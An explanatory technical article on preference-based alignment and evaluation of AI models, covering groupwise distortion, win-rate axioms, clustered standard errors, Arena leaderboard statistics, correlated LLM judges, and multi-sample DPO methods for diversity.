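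A model that does well on average can still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the model tailor its answers to what it knows about each user. The developer lists the groups in advance, and a user may belong to several. Their algorithm needs one comparison per user. They prove that, with enough data, it achieves the same distortion limit in every listed group at once. The number of comparisons required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it also rises as the smallest group shrinks. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the restriction on training allows the model to give it, distortion in that group approaches 1. If group membership doesn't help predict preferences, no algorithm can beat the general limit.

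A test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to simulate one comparison per person and to measure how much value each group received. The six overlapping groups were the whole population and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In the group that fared worst, the average distortion (lower is better) was 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 when the coffee was chosen at random. Nash learning did worse than random choice for that group, despite being trained on everybody's preferences, because it raised the average value for the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

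In a second test, an LLM rated six answers to why the sky is blue while playing people of different ages, education and tastes. The new method's worst-group distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning. Brodkey and colleagues describe both tests as exploratory, and they chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data. The main results also used simulated judges who always followed their own ratings, a case the theory's guarantees don't cover, but the results were similar with noisy judges. The method still requires someone to know which groups matter and who belongs to them.

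Another way to recover lost information is to record how long each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, so she decides sooner when her preference is stronger. In the Pell Grant example, the students who need the grant would choose quickly and the others would hesitate. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and times together can reveal the average preference, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a cautious person would be mistaken for someone with weak preferences. They tested the method on simulated data and on choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, but not on chatbot responses, which take time to read.

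### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make the strongest case for judging models by verdicts on outputs. They ask how to grade a model using only a distribution of requests, an opponent's responses, and the probability that a judge prefers one response to another. They require the grade to reflect both preferences and prevalence.

When there is only one request, and the model and its opponent each have one fixed response, a grade that respects preferences must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. Otherwise, a model that gave only the worse response could still get a high grade. To respect prevalence, the grade must be an average weighted by how often each case occurs. If a model behaves like model 1 in 30% of cases and like model 2 in the rest, its grade must be 30% of model 1's grade plus 70% of model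 2's. The grade must average over requests and opponents in the same way. This rules out, for example, grading a model by how well it ranks stored pairs of responses that it would rarely write itself.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that only one family of grades meets these requirements:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim A,\;y'\sim B}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $h$ is any strictly increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the grade is the ordinary win rate.

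Win rate has practical advantages too. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that an analyst can estimate it without assuming the Bradley-Terry formula, so it still makes sense when preferences are circular. Sriraman and Block question whether a true numerical reward exists if people only compare responses. On this view, A's 66% is close to something we can observe, while the −20 depends on an assumption about the judge's mistakes. But they also prove that a reward function can order typical pairs of responses almost perfectly and still lead to a large loss in average reward, which is a concern for anyone who thinks the size of the differences is real.

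The proof doesn't settle which assistant the company should choose. If $h$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the grade is the average difference in reward, as Zhang and Ranganath point out. So the 66% that favours A and the −1.1 that favours B both belong to the family, and both respect preferences and prevalence as defined. Choosing $h$ means deciding how much a near-certain loss should count. With an error-free judge, even that choice is unavailable, because every probability is 0, 1 or, for a tie, one half, so a slightly worse response gets the same grade as a deadly one.

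The requirement that the grade be an average rules out preferences about variety. Suppose a judge grades models by win rate plus entropy. A model that always gives the same response has zero entropy, so her grade respects preferences as Zhang and Ranganath define them. But mixing "always 3" with "always 7" creates entropy that neither has alone, so her grade isn't an average. Zhang and Ranganath defend the requirement on the grounds that a grade should weight responses by how often the model gives them. Entropy is calculated from those frequencies too, so this defence doesn't show that her grade is wrong. The hospital's limit on serious errors violates both this requirement and independence. Zhang and Ranganath claim only that theirs is the one kind of grade grounded in pairwise data without further assumptions, and such a limit is a further assumption that can't be learned from comparing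 pairs of responses.

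## How does the choice change the statistical analysis?

The choice changes what counts as one independent observation. When people compare outputs, each input is usually one observation, even if many people voted on it. Comparing whole models gives one observation per judge, however many outputs each judge read. An analyst who counts each vote or output separately will overestimate how certain the result is.

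Suppose ten judges all compare the same 100 pairs of responses. They cast 1,000 votes, but the ten votes on each pair depend on the same two responses and tend to agree. Using ten LLM judges, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared treating each vote as an observation with treating each pair as one. They drew 5,000 samples of 100 pairs from one category of a test set that labels one response in each pair as better, and checked whether the judges significantly preferred the better responses. The preference was significant in 79% of the samples when they counted votes, but in 52% when they counted pairs. The size of the problem depends on the material, and for maths questions the two methods almost always agreed.

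The right unit also depends on how far the claim should reach:

| The claim should hold for | What the analyst needs many of |
|---|---|
| New inputs | Inputs |
| New outputs from the same models | Separately drawn outputs |
| New judges | Judges |
| New models trained in the same way | Training runs |

### Several verdicts on one input

Suppose there are $P$ inputs with $m$ verdicts on each, and every verdict favours model A with probability $p$. The variance of the estimated win rate is

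$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Pm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same input. The fraction is the variance that $Pm$ independent verdicts would have. The bracket is the *design effect*, which measures how much the shared inputs inflate it. It comes from adding up the $m$ verdicts on one input, which contributes $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each $\rho$ times as large as a variance. The square root of the whole expression is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth.

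Verdicts on the same input correlate because A's response is clearly better on some inputs and clearly worse on others. If the models are about equal overall, a correlation of 0.2 means A's chance of winning has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across inputs.

Now suppose A's true win rate is 55%, and the analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting that it isn't 50%. This chance is the *power* of the test. With the usual 5% significance level, she needs

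$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.5\cdot 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\cdot 0.45}\big)^2}{0.05^2}\approx 780$$

independent verdicts. The 1.96 is how many standard errors from 50% a result must lie to count as significant, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that lets 80% of results get that far. With ten verdicts per input and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, and she needs about 2,200 verdicts:

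| Verdicts per input | Inputs needed | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 2 | 470 | 940 |
| 5 | 280 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 220 | 2,200 |
| Unlimited | 157 | Unlimited |

New inputs are usually cheap, so one verdict on each is the best use of the judges' time. Repeated verdicts make sense when inputs are expensive, for example when specialists have to write them. Either way, small leads take many verdicts to detect, about 19,600 independent ones for a 51% win rate.

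The analyst can get the standard error right without knowing the correlation by averaging the verdicts on each input and treating the averages as her data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses another standard remedy, resampling whole questions along with everything that belongs to them. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors and for the sample size.

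Comparing many models also raises the chance of a false positive. Ten models form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would show a difference in about two of them on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, therefore corrects for every pair of models, including pairs the analyst doesn't plan to report.

### Inputs and judges together

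Judges differ too. If one person likes brief answers and another likes thorough ones, each will lean towards the same model on input after input. Statisticians call inputs and judges *crossed* when every judge sees every input. The variance of the win rate then has three parts:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{input}}}{P}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{PJ}$$

Here $J$ is the number of judges, and the three $\sigma^2$ terms are the variance between inputs, the variance between judges, and the remaining variance, which includes one judge's particular reaction to one input.

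Suppose ten judges each compare the models on the same 220 inputs, and A wins 55% of the 2,200 verdicts. Verdicts on the same input have a correlation of 0.2, as before, and A's win rate varies between judges with a standard deviation of 11 points. For a claim about only what these ten people would prefer on new inputs, the standard error is 1.8 points, so A's lead is clear. The standard error rises to 3.9 points for a claim about people in general, and a win rate 5 points above even could then easily be luck.

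Adding judges reduces the standard error here much more than adding inputs, which barely helps. Even a million inputs would leave it at 3.5 points. If 220 judges each compared the models on ten inputs, the total number of verdicts would not change, but the standard error would fall to 1.9 points.

### When judges compare whole models

When each judge gives one verdict, the sample size is the number of judges. If 40 people try two assistants and 28 choose B, B's share is 70%, with a standard error of 7 points and a 95% interval from about 56% to 84%. Having each person read five hundred responses instead of five doesn't increase the sample size, though it can make them better at spotting which model suits them, which may move the true share further from 50%.

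When judges compare whole models, detecting a 70% preference with 80% power takes about 47 judges. Detecting a 55% preference takes 780, the same as when comparing single outputs, but each verdict on whole models may take weeks of use.

The judges must also be independent of one another. If colleagues in an office discuss the two assistants, they may all adopt the opinion of whoever spoke first. The unit of analysis is then closer to the office than to the individual judge.

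Sharing outputs is a bigger risk, because it looks like good experimental practice. Suppose every judge sees the same 25 outputs from each model. If the worse model was lucky in its 25, a thousand careful judges may nearly all choose it, and the interval around their verdict will be tiny. The interval describes what people think of those 50 outputs. In the formula, the variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J}$$

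and only the second term shrinks as judges join. The remedy is to draw a new set of outputs for each judge. Differences between sets then show up as differences between verdicts, so the ordinary standard error covers both.

### Claims about a training method

Showing that one training method is better than another requires different evidence from showing that one model is better than another, even when both claims are based on the same win rates. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so the same method produces a different model each time.

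*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new method using fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched a standard method that used 200,000. The researchers measured each trained model's win rate against the untrained starting point on 1,000 prompts not used in training. A large reward model stood in for people, and they averaged its preference probabilities instead of drawing a winner each time. This is a good way to reduce noise. If verdicts on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2, averaging would cut the standard error for two nearly equal models from 1.6 percentage points to 0.7, the same as collecting unlimited verdicts on every prompt. However, each win rate would still describe only one trained model.

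Suppose two methods each produce models whose true win rates vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between one run of each then has a standard error of 4.2 points, before counting any error from prompts or judges, so a lead of 5 points is weak evidence that one method is better. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the same lead is good evidence. With only one run of each, the analyst can't estimate how much the runs vary.

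Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence that chance in training can matter. They trained two LLM judges that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The correlation between the two judges' mistakes was 0.36 to 0.39, not far above the average of 0.24 between different models. Judges that made identical mistakes would have a correlation of 1. The seed therefore changed which questions the judge got wrong, though this doesn't show how much it changed overall quality.

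### Reading 25 outputs from each model

A judge who reads 25 outputs from each of two models can give 25 verdicts on pairs of outputs or one verdict on the two sets. Both methods require the same reading, so we can compare how often each identifies the better model.

Suppose the quality of each model's outputs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and A's average is 0.2 higher. Suppose also that the judge perceives quality without error and wants the model with the higher average. In a single pair, the difference in quality has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of $1 + 1 = 2$. She prefers A's output with probability

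$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)=\Phi(0.141)\approx 56\%$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Averaging 25 outputs divides the variance by 25, so an ideal verdict on the two sets is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{2/25}}\right)=\Phi(0.707)\approx 76\%$$

If she judges 25 pairs instead, the majority favours A when A wins at least 13:

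$$\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.556^k\,0.444^{25-k}\approx 71\%$$

The majority vote does worse because it ignores how much better each winner was. When differences in quality are small, counting wins loses about 36% of the information in the outputs. A majority vote would need about 39 pairs to reach 76%, and with 25 pairs it is as reliable as an ideal verdict on two sets of 16 outputs.

A real judge will struggle to match the ideal one when she has to remember 50 texts. If she remembers only ten outputs from each set, she is right 67% of the time, less often than the majority. She can also misjudge the sets as a whole. If her estimate of the difference between their averages is typically off by 0.21, about as much as the difference itself, she loses her advantage over the majority.

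An error about a single pair of outputs matters less than an error about a whole set, which can decide the result by itself. If a rater's perception of the difference in each pair is typically off by 0.5, her majority verdict across the pairs is still right 70% of the time, because her separate errors tend to cancel out.

Verdicts on pairs also show how strong the evidence is. If A wins 15 of 25 pairs, its win rate is 60% with a standard error of 10 points, so we shouldn't be very confident that A is better. A single verdict for A on the whole sets has no standard error, and estimating one requires more judges with fresh sets.

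Finally, verdicts on pairs can be sorted by kind of input. A's 15 wins might be nine out of ten on programming and six out of fifteen on letters. With so few verdicts, this split would be only weak evidence, but the analyst could use it to decide where to collect more. Verdicts on whole sets have advantages that this calculation leaves out. For example, only a judge who sees the outputs together can object that they are all alike.

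### One score per model

A leaderboard has to order hundreds of models, most of which have met only some of the others. The best-known one is Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena. A user sends a prompt, two models respond, and the user votes. The leaderboard then gives each model $i$ one Bradley-Terry score $\theta_i$, choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable:

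$$\max_\theta \sum_n \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{\text{winner of vote } n}\,-\,\theta_{\text{loser of vote } n})}}$$

The formula cannot represent ties, so Chatbot Arena counted each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

The prompt doesn't appear in the formula either. Suppose A beats B on 90% of programming prompts and 30% of all others, and half of the prompts are about programming. A wins 60% of votes overall, so the fitted scores predict a 60% chance on every prompt, which is too low for programming prompts and too high for the rest. Arena partly addresses this by publishing separate rankings for categories such as coding.

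The overall ranking also depends on the mix of prompts, which changes over time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons in March 2026 and started counting those votes in May. The prompts in these chats are longer and harder, and more of them are about code. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added older votes of this kind.

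Arena also partly decides which models are compared. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a rank and allows new and leading models to appear more often. The fit reweights the votes to compensate for the uneven sampling.

### Adjusting for style

Voters tend to like long, heavily formatted answers. To separate this from the content, LMSYS (2024), the group where the leaderboard started, added terms for style to the formula:

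$$\text{log-odds that A wins}=\theta_A-\theta_B+\beta_1 d_1+\beta_2 d_2+\dots$$

Each $d$ is the difference between the two responses in length or in the number of headers, bold passages or list items. The fit estimates each $\beta$, the effect of that feature on votes, together with the scores. Suppose A wins 60% of votes against B, a log-odds of 0.41, and A's greater length accounts for 0.25 of the 0.41. The remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54% at equal length. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the features.

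The adjusted score estimates which model would win if the styles were the same. Whether the adjustment is appropriate depends on why people prefer long answers. It removes a bias if they are impressed by length itself, but it removes some of the difference in quality if long answers are more complete. Style effects also vary with the task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that they were different for models that search the web, and it went back to the plain formula for that ranking while it studied them.

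Arena now uses the same technique to correct for other biases. In the chats it turned into comparisons, voters favoured the response on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the formula for each of these biases.

### Intervals and ranks

The traditional way to get an interval for a score is the *bootstrap*. The analyst draws a new data set of the same size from the votes, allowing repeats, then fits the scores again, and does this many times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. LMArena has since switched to a formula that calculates intervals directly, which is partly why its published code runs more than 30 times as fast as the old version.

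Resampling individual votes treats them as independent, so someone who voted fifty times counts as fifty people. For the confidence interval to reflect differences between people, the analyst would have to resample voters, for the same reason that she resamples whole inputs when each has several verdicts.

Arena turns the intervals into a *rank spread*, the range from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper bounds exceed its lower bound. Suppose A's interval runs from 1490 to 1510, B's from 1484 to 1500 and C's from 1464 to 1476. A and B could each be first or second, and C is third.

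Arena's rule can treat two models as tied even when a direct test would distinguish them. If the two scores have independent errors with the same standard error, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, but the confidence intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9.

The intervals are also valid only if nobody picked the model because of its score. Arena lets developers privately test several unreleased versions. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high. Arena labels the score of a model tested this way "preliminary" until it has collected enough new votes after the release. The new votes don't have this bias, because they weren't used to choose the version.

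### Rankings that depend on two votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination of votes is impossible, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed. The method can miss a small set of votes that would change the order, but any change it reports does occur when those votes are removed.

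| Data | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena, people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the change was between two versions of GPT-4. Both removed votes were losses by the same version to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because a vote changes a score in proportion to how unexpected it was. Losing to an opponent it should beat 95% of the time lowers a model's score almost twice as much as losing to an equal.

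A ranking may be sound even if removing a small percentage of the votes would reverse it. Suppose two models meet 10,000 times and A wins 5,100. A's lead is two standard errors, which is statistically significant, but removing 201 of its wins, or about 2% of the votes, would reverse it. With a million votes, removing about 0.2% would reverse a lead of two standard errors. The test also chooses the votes whose removal hurts the leader most, whereas random removal would take votes from both models.

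Two votes is still very few. Chance alone moves the balance by dozens of votes when models meet thousands of times, so the two versions of GPT-4 were effectively tied, and a list that showed one above the other was misleading. Intervals should reveal such ties, but Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards where the intervals left a single model in first place. That model lost its position when the researchers removed a small share of the votes.

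MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions with expert judges, had the most robust rankings. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because of the questions and the experts. But it also covered only six models, so its top two may simply have been further apart. They recommend that all leaderboards ask voters how confident they are and use prompts that separate good models from very good ones.

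### How many judges a panel is worth

Since July 2026, Arena has used reward models as well as votes to rank models, according to its *Product Changelog*. A reward model can score any number of outputs, so the error from sampling inputs can be made as small as one likes by scoring outputs for more inputs. This doesn't reduce the reward model's own errors, and adding other automated judges helps only if their errors are different.

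If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, their *effective number* is

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as that of the actual judges. The denominator in its formula is again the design effect, now applied to judges of the same item instead of verdicts on the same input. The effective number stays below $1/\rho$ no matter how many judges are added.

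Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLM judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=2.18$$

and no number of similar judges could exceed about 2.6. On 51 of the 1,000 questions all nine were wrong, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges would have reached about 94%. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

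More capable judges aren't necessarily more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' main experiment, ten small judges had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right more than 90% of the time, but had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Combining six leading models with five small ones raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8.

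The effective number doesn't measure accuracy, though. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven.

How much a panel is worth also depends on what it is for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used three sets of questions of the same kind as Kohli's. When an answer was simply right or wrong, 32 judges were worth about two. When the aim was to reproduce the share of people who gave each answer, they were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people.

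For a win rate, treating each pair as one observation accounts for judges who agree too much about particular pairs. It doesn't correct a bias that judges share across all pairs, such as a preference for long answers. If they share such a bias, adding more inputs narrows the interval but leaves the estimate biased.

Differences in reliability can cause the same trouble. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the difference in scores in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number $\gamma_k$, which is larger the more sharply judge $k$ distinguishes good models from bad. In their simulations, 95% intervals from this formula contained the true score about 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary formula, which assumes equally sharp judges, contained it less often, and even less often as the data grew.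 But $\gamma_k$ measures how well a judge fits the ranking the judges jointly produce, so a bias they all share would look like reliability.

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that ranking models without knowing the correct answers depends heavily on assumptions about the judges. If an LLM judge marks responses only as good or bad, does better than chance, and makes the same kinds of mistake about every model, its marks determine the correct ranking. With three or more grades, the ranking can remain undetermined even with unlimited data.

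An analyst can avoid relying on those assumptions alone by checking the judges against a reference. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples, which the analyst can use to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes that several judges share.

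## Can a model be trained on comparisons of sets or of whole models?

Developers can train a model on comparisons of sets of outputs, or even on only repeated judgments of which of two versions of the model is better. But they usually score a set by averaging its outputs' scores, and an average can't reflect a preference for variety. Judgments of whole models can reflect that preference, but the number of judgments needed grows steeply with the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

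### How a comparison of two outputs changes a model

Most of the methods for sets modify *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, the shortcut that skips fitting a separate reward function. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It has the same goal as standard training from human feedback, which is a high average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Call the original model the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and let $\beta$ set the size of the penalty. The model that best meets this goal gives each response the probability

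$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta h(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

So we can read a reward off the model itself by checking how much more likely a response has become. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a request, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. What remains, $\beta h(y)$, is the response's *implicit reward*. DPO looks for the model under which the judge's verdicts would have been most probable, by minimising

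$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta h(y_w) - \beta h(y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $y_w$ is the response the judge preferred, $y_l$ is the one she rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley-Terry curve.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, every $h$ is zero and the formula gives the preferred response a 50% chance of winning. If training makes that response ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the chance rises to 61%. If the rejected response's probability stays the same, the preferred one must become 22,000 times as likely for the chance to reach 73%. The probability of a 200-word response is a product of 200 probabilities, so raising each by about 5% is enough.

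Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The steps are largest when the model ranks the rejected response higher, and they shrink as it ranks the preferred response further ahead.

### Replacing outputs with groups

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the random-digit task, extended DPO to groups of outputs. The data now contain a winning group and a losing group for each request, with $k$ outputs in each. *Multi-sample DPO* replaces the implicit reward of a single output with the average over its group:

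$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mDPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(y_{w,i}) - \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h(y_{l,j})\right)$$

With one output per group, this is ordinary DPO.

They did the same for *identity preference optimization* (IPO), which addresses a weakness of DPO. If the verdicts on a pair always favor the same output, DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, however far the model drifts from the reference. IPO's loss is instead the squared distance between this gap and a fixed target of $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a number the developer chooses.

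The group version of IPO needs a correction. The average over a few outputs is a noisy estimate of the average over everything the model might produce, and squaring turns noise in either direction into extra loss. Suppose the true gap is exactly on target, the values of $h$ have a variance of 1 in each group, and each group has five outputs. The loss should be zero but comes out at $1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4$ on average. Training could then lower the loss by making the values within a group more alike, which nobody asked for. *Multi-sample IPO* therefore subtracts an estimate of the excess:

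$$\left(\bar h_w - \bar h_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma_w^2}{k} - \frac{\hat\sigma_l^2}{k}$$

where $\bar h$ is a group's average and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance within it. Wang and colleagues found no equally simple correction for multi-sample DPO, because its curve isn't a square. In their simulation the uncorrected estimate was worse for small groups and about as good for large ones.

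### Numbers, portraits and stories

For the random-number test, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on about 3,000 pairs of groups. Only the winning group in each pair followed a uniform distribution over an interval. They then gave the trained models 100 new requests for a random number and counted how often one model's answers had higher entropy than another's. Multi-sample IPO beat ordinary IPO on 95% of the requests, and multi-sample DPO beat ordinary DPO on 80%. Ordinary IPO and DPO also beat plain fine-tuning, which only imitates good examples, on 98% and 99% of requests, so comparing single outputs had already made the numbers more even.

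The second test used an image generator and portraits of people in 50 occupations, and the researchers kept ten of the occupations for testing. Each winning group had six portraits, one for every combination of two genders and three races. The losing groups came from the unmodified generator. The researchers measured diversity with the *Simpson diversity index*, the chance that two randomly chosen pictures fall into different categories. Its maximum is 0.5 for two genders and 0.67 for three races.

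| Model | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Fine-tuned on the winning portraits | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| Fine-tuned, then multi-sample DPO | 0.353 | 0.516 |

If every occupation had the same mix, these gender scores would correspond to splits of about 94 to 6 for the original model, 83 to 17 with DPO and 77 to 23 with multi-sample DPO. Multi-sample DPO did best, but about 85% of its improvement over the original came from fine-tuning on the balanced portraits. DPO on single pairs undid a small part of the effect of fine-tuning.

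In the third test, the winning groups were stories that a language model wrote after being told to use five different genres. The losing groups were stories by an older model given no instruction about genre. An LLM judge identified the genres of the trained models' stories. The distance of the genre mix from a perfectly even one, which would score 0, was 0.170 with DPO and 0.142 with DPO on groups of five. With IPO, using groups of five reduced the distance from 0.125 to 0.050. The judge also scored quality out of 14, and groups of five raised DPO's score from 10.6 to 11.5. Because different models wrote the winning and losing stories, the groups differed in quality as well as genre.

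In all of these tests, the researchers decided in advance that the varied group would win and built the groups to fit that rule, and no person compared two groups.

### Where the variety comes from

Multi-sample DPO scores a group by averaging over its members, so a group with one 3 and one 7 scores exactly halfway between a group of two 3s and a group of two 7s. As with average reward, the mixed group can't outscore both of the others, even though a judge who wants variety would prefer it to either.

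The models became more varied anyway because of what the researchers put in the groups. Suppose the original model answers 7 half the time and gives each of the other nine digits equally often. If it supplies the losing groups and the winning groups are drawn uniformly, 7 makes up 50% of the losers and 10% of the winners. Training then lowers the probability of 7, just as it would if 7 were a bad answer. Nothing in the multi-sample loss stops the decline at 10%, and with large groups the loss keeps falling as the probability of 7 approaches zero. Wang and colleagues added a term that rewards the model for giving high probability to the winning outputs, and a uniform distribution maximizes that term. They also needed the term because without it the model tended to give numbers outside the requested interval.

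Single pairs built from the same material contain the same information. Let $p(y)$ be the share of output $y$ among the winners and $q(y)$ its share among the losers. If the pairs are random, output $y$ beats $y'$ with odds of

$$\frac{p(y)\,q(y')}{p(y')\,q(y)} = \frac{p(y)/q(y)}{p(y')/q(y')}$$

which fits the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with scores of $\log\big(p(y)/q(y)\big)$. When the original model supplies the losers and $\beta$ is 1, the model that minimises the DPO loss gives every output the probability $q(y)\cdot p(y)/q(y) = p(y)$. In principle, then, ordinary DPO can learn to pick digits uniformly without ever seeing a group. The preference for variety is in the labels, which an honest judge of single digits would never have given.

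Suppose a model answers 3 on 90% of requests and 7 on the rest. A judge compares groups of two answers and always prefers a mixed group to two identical answers. Mixed groups will beat two 3s 81 times for every time they beat two 7s. Multi-sample DPO with $\beta = 1$, trained until the loss stops falling, turns this into a model that answers 7 on 99.9% of requests, as if the judge preferred 7s rather than mixed groups.

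One of two ways around this is for the developer to take a small training step, draw new groups from the changed model, and ask for verdicts again. Once the model answers 3 and 7 equally often, a group of two 3s loses as often as a group of two 7s, so training no longer pushes the model toward either answer. This method requires new verdicts in every round.

The other way is to fit a reward function that takes a whole set as its input. A neural network can give the mixed set the highest score, and reinforcement learning can then train the model to produce sets that score well. Li, Singh and Grover (2024), in *PopAlign*, describe this version before switching to one based on DPO. The DPO version no longer rewards variety, because an image generator draws each picture independently, so the probability of a set is the product of the probabilities of its pictures. The logarithm turns this product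 into a sum, and the set's implicit reward becomes a sum of rewards for single pictures.

### Other methods for sets

*PopAlign* shows why researchers build their sets instead of sampling them. Of 100 pictures that a popular image generator produced for "doctor", 6 showed women, and for "engineer" none did. At the rate for "doctor", a random set of five pictures has a 73% chance of containing no women, so a judge would mostly be comparing one all-male set with another. Li and colleagues made their winning sets by adding words to the request, as in "Asian male engineer" or "female engineer", and their losing sets from the plain request. They used a program that classifies faces to check that the pictures matched.

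Their loss goes further than averaging and no longer compares sets. To save computation, they replace the set objective with a lower bound that treats one picture at a time. Training then raises the probability of every picture from a winning set and lowers the probability of every picture from a losing set.

PopAlign still worked better than fine-tuning on the winning sets. Gender imbalance, measured as the distance from an ideal mix, fell from 0.417 to 0.307 with fine-tuning and to 0.184 with PopAlign. Racial imbalance fell from 0.666 to 0.471 with fine-tuning and to 0.258 with PopAlign. Fine-tuning also lowered one standard score for picture quality from 25.2 to 21.6, while the score was 25.9 with PopAlign. Because PopAlign trains on single pictures, its advantage must come from using bad examples as well as good ones, not from comparing sets.

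A small simulation suggests how bad examples help. It started with a distribution of three clusters. Two were unbalanced, and the third was unrelated to the bias, as trees and buildings might be for an image generator. The training data left out the third cluster. Fine-tuning and PopAlign both balanced the first two, but fine-tuning wiped out the third while PopAlign kept it.

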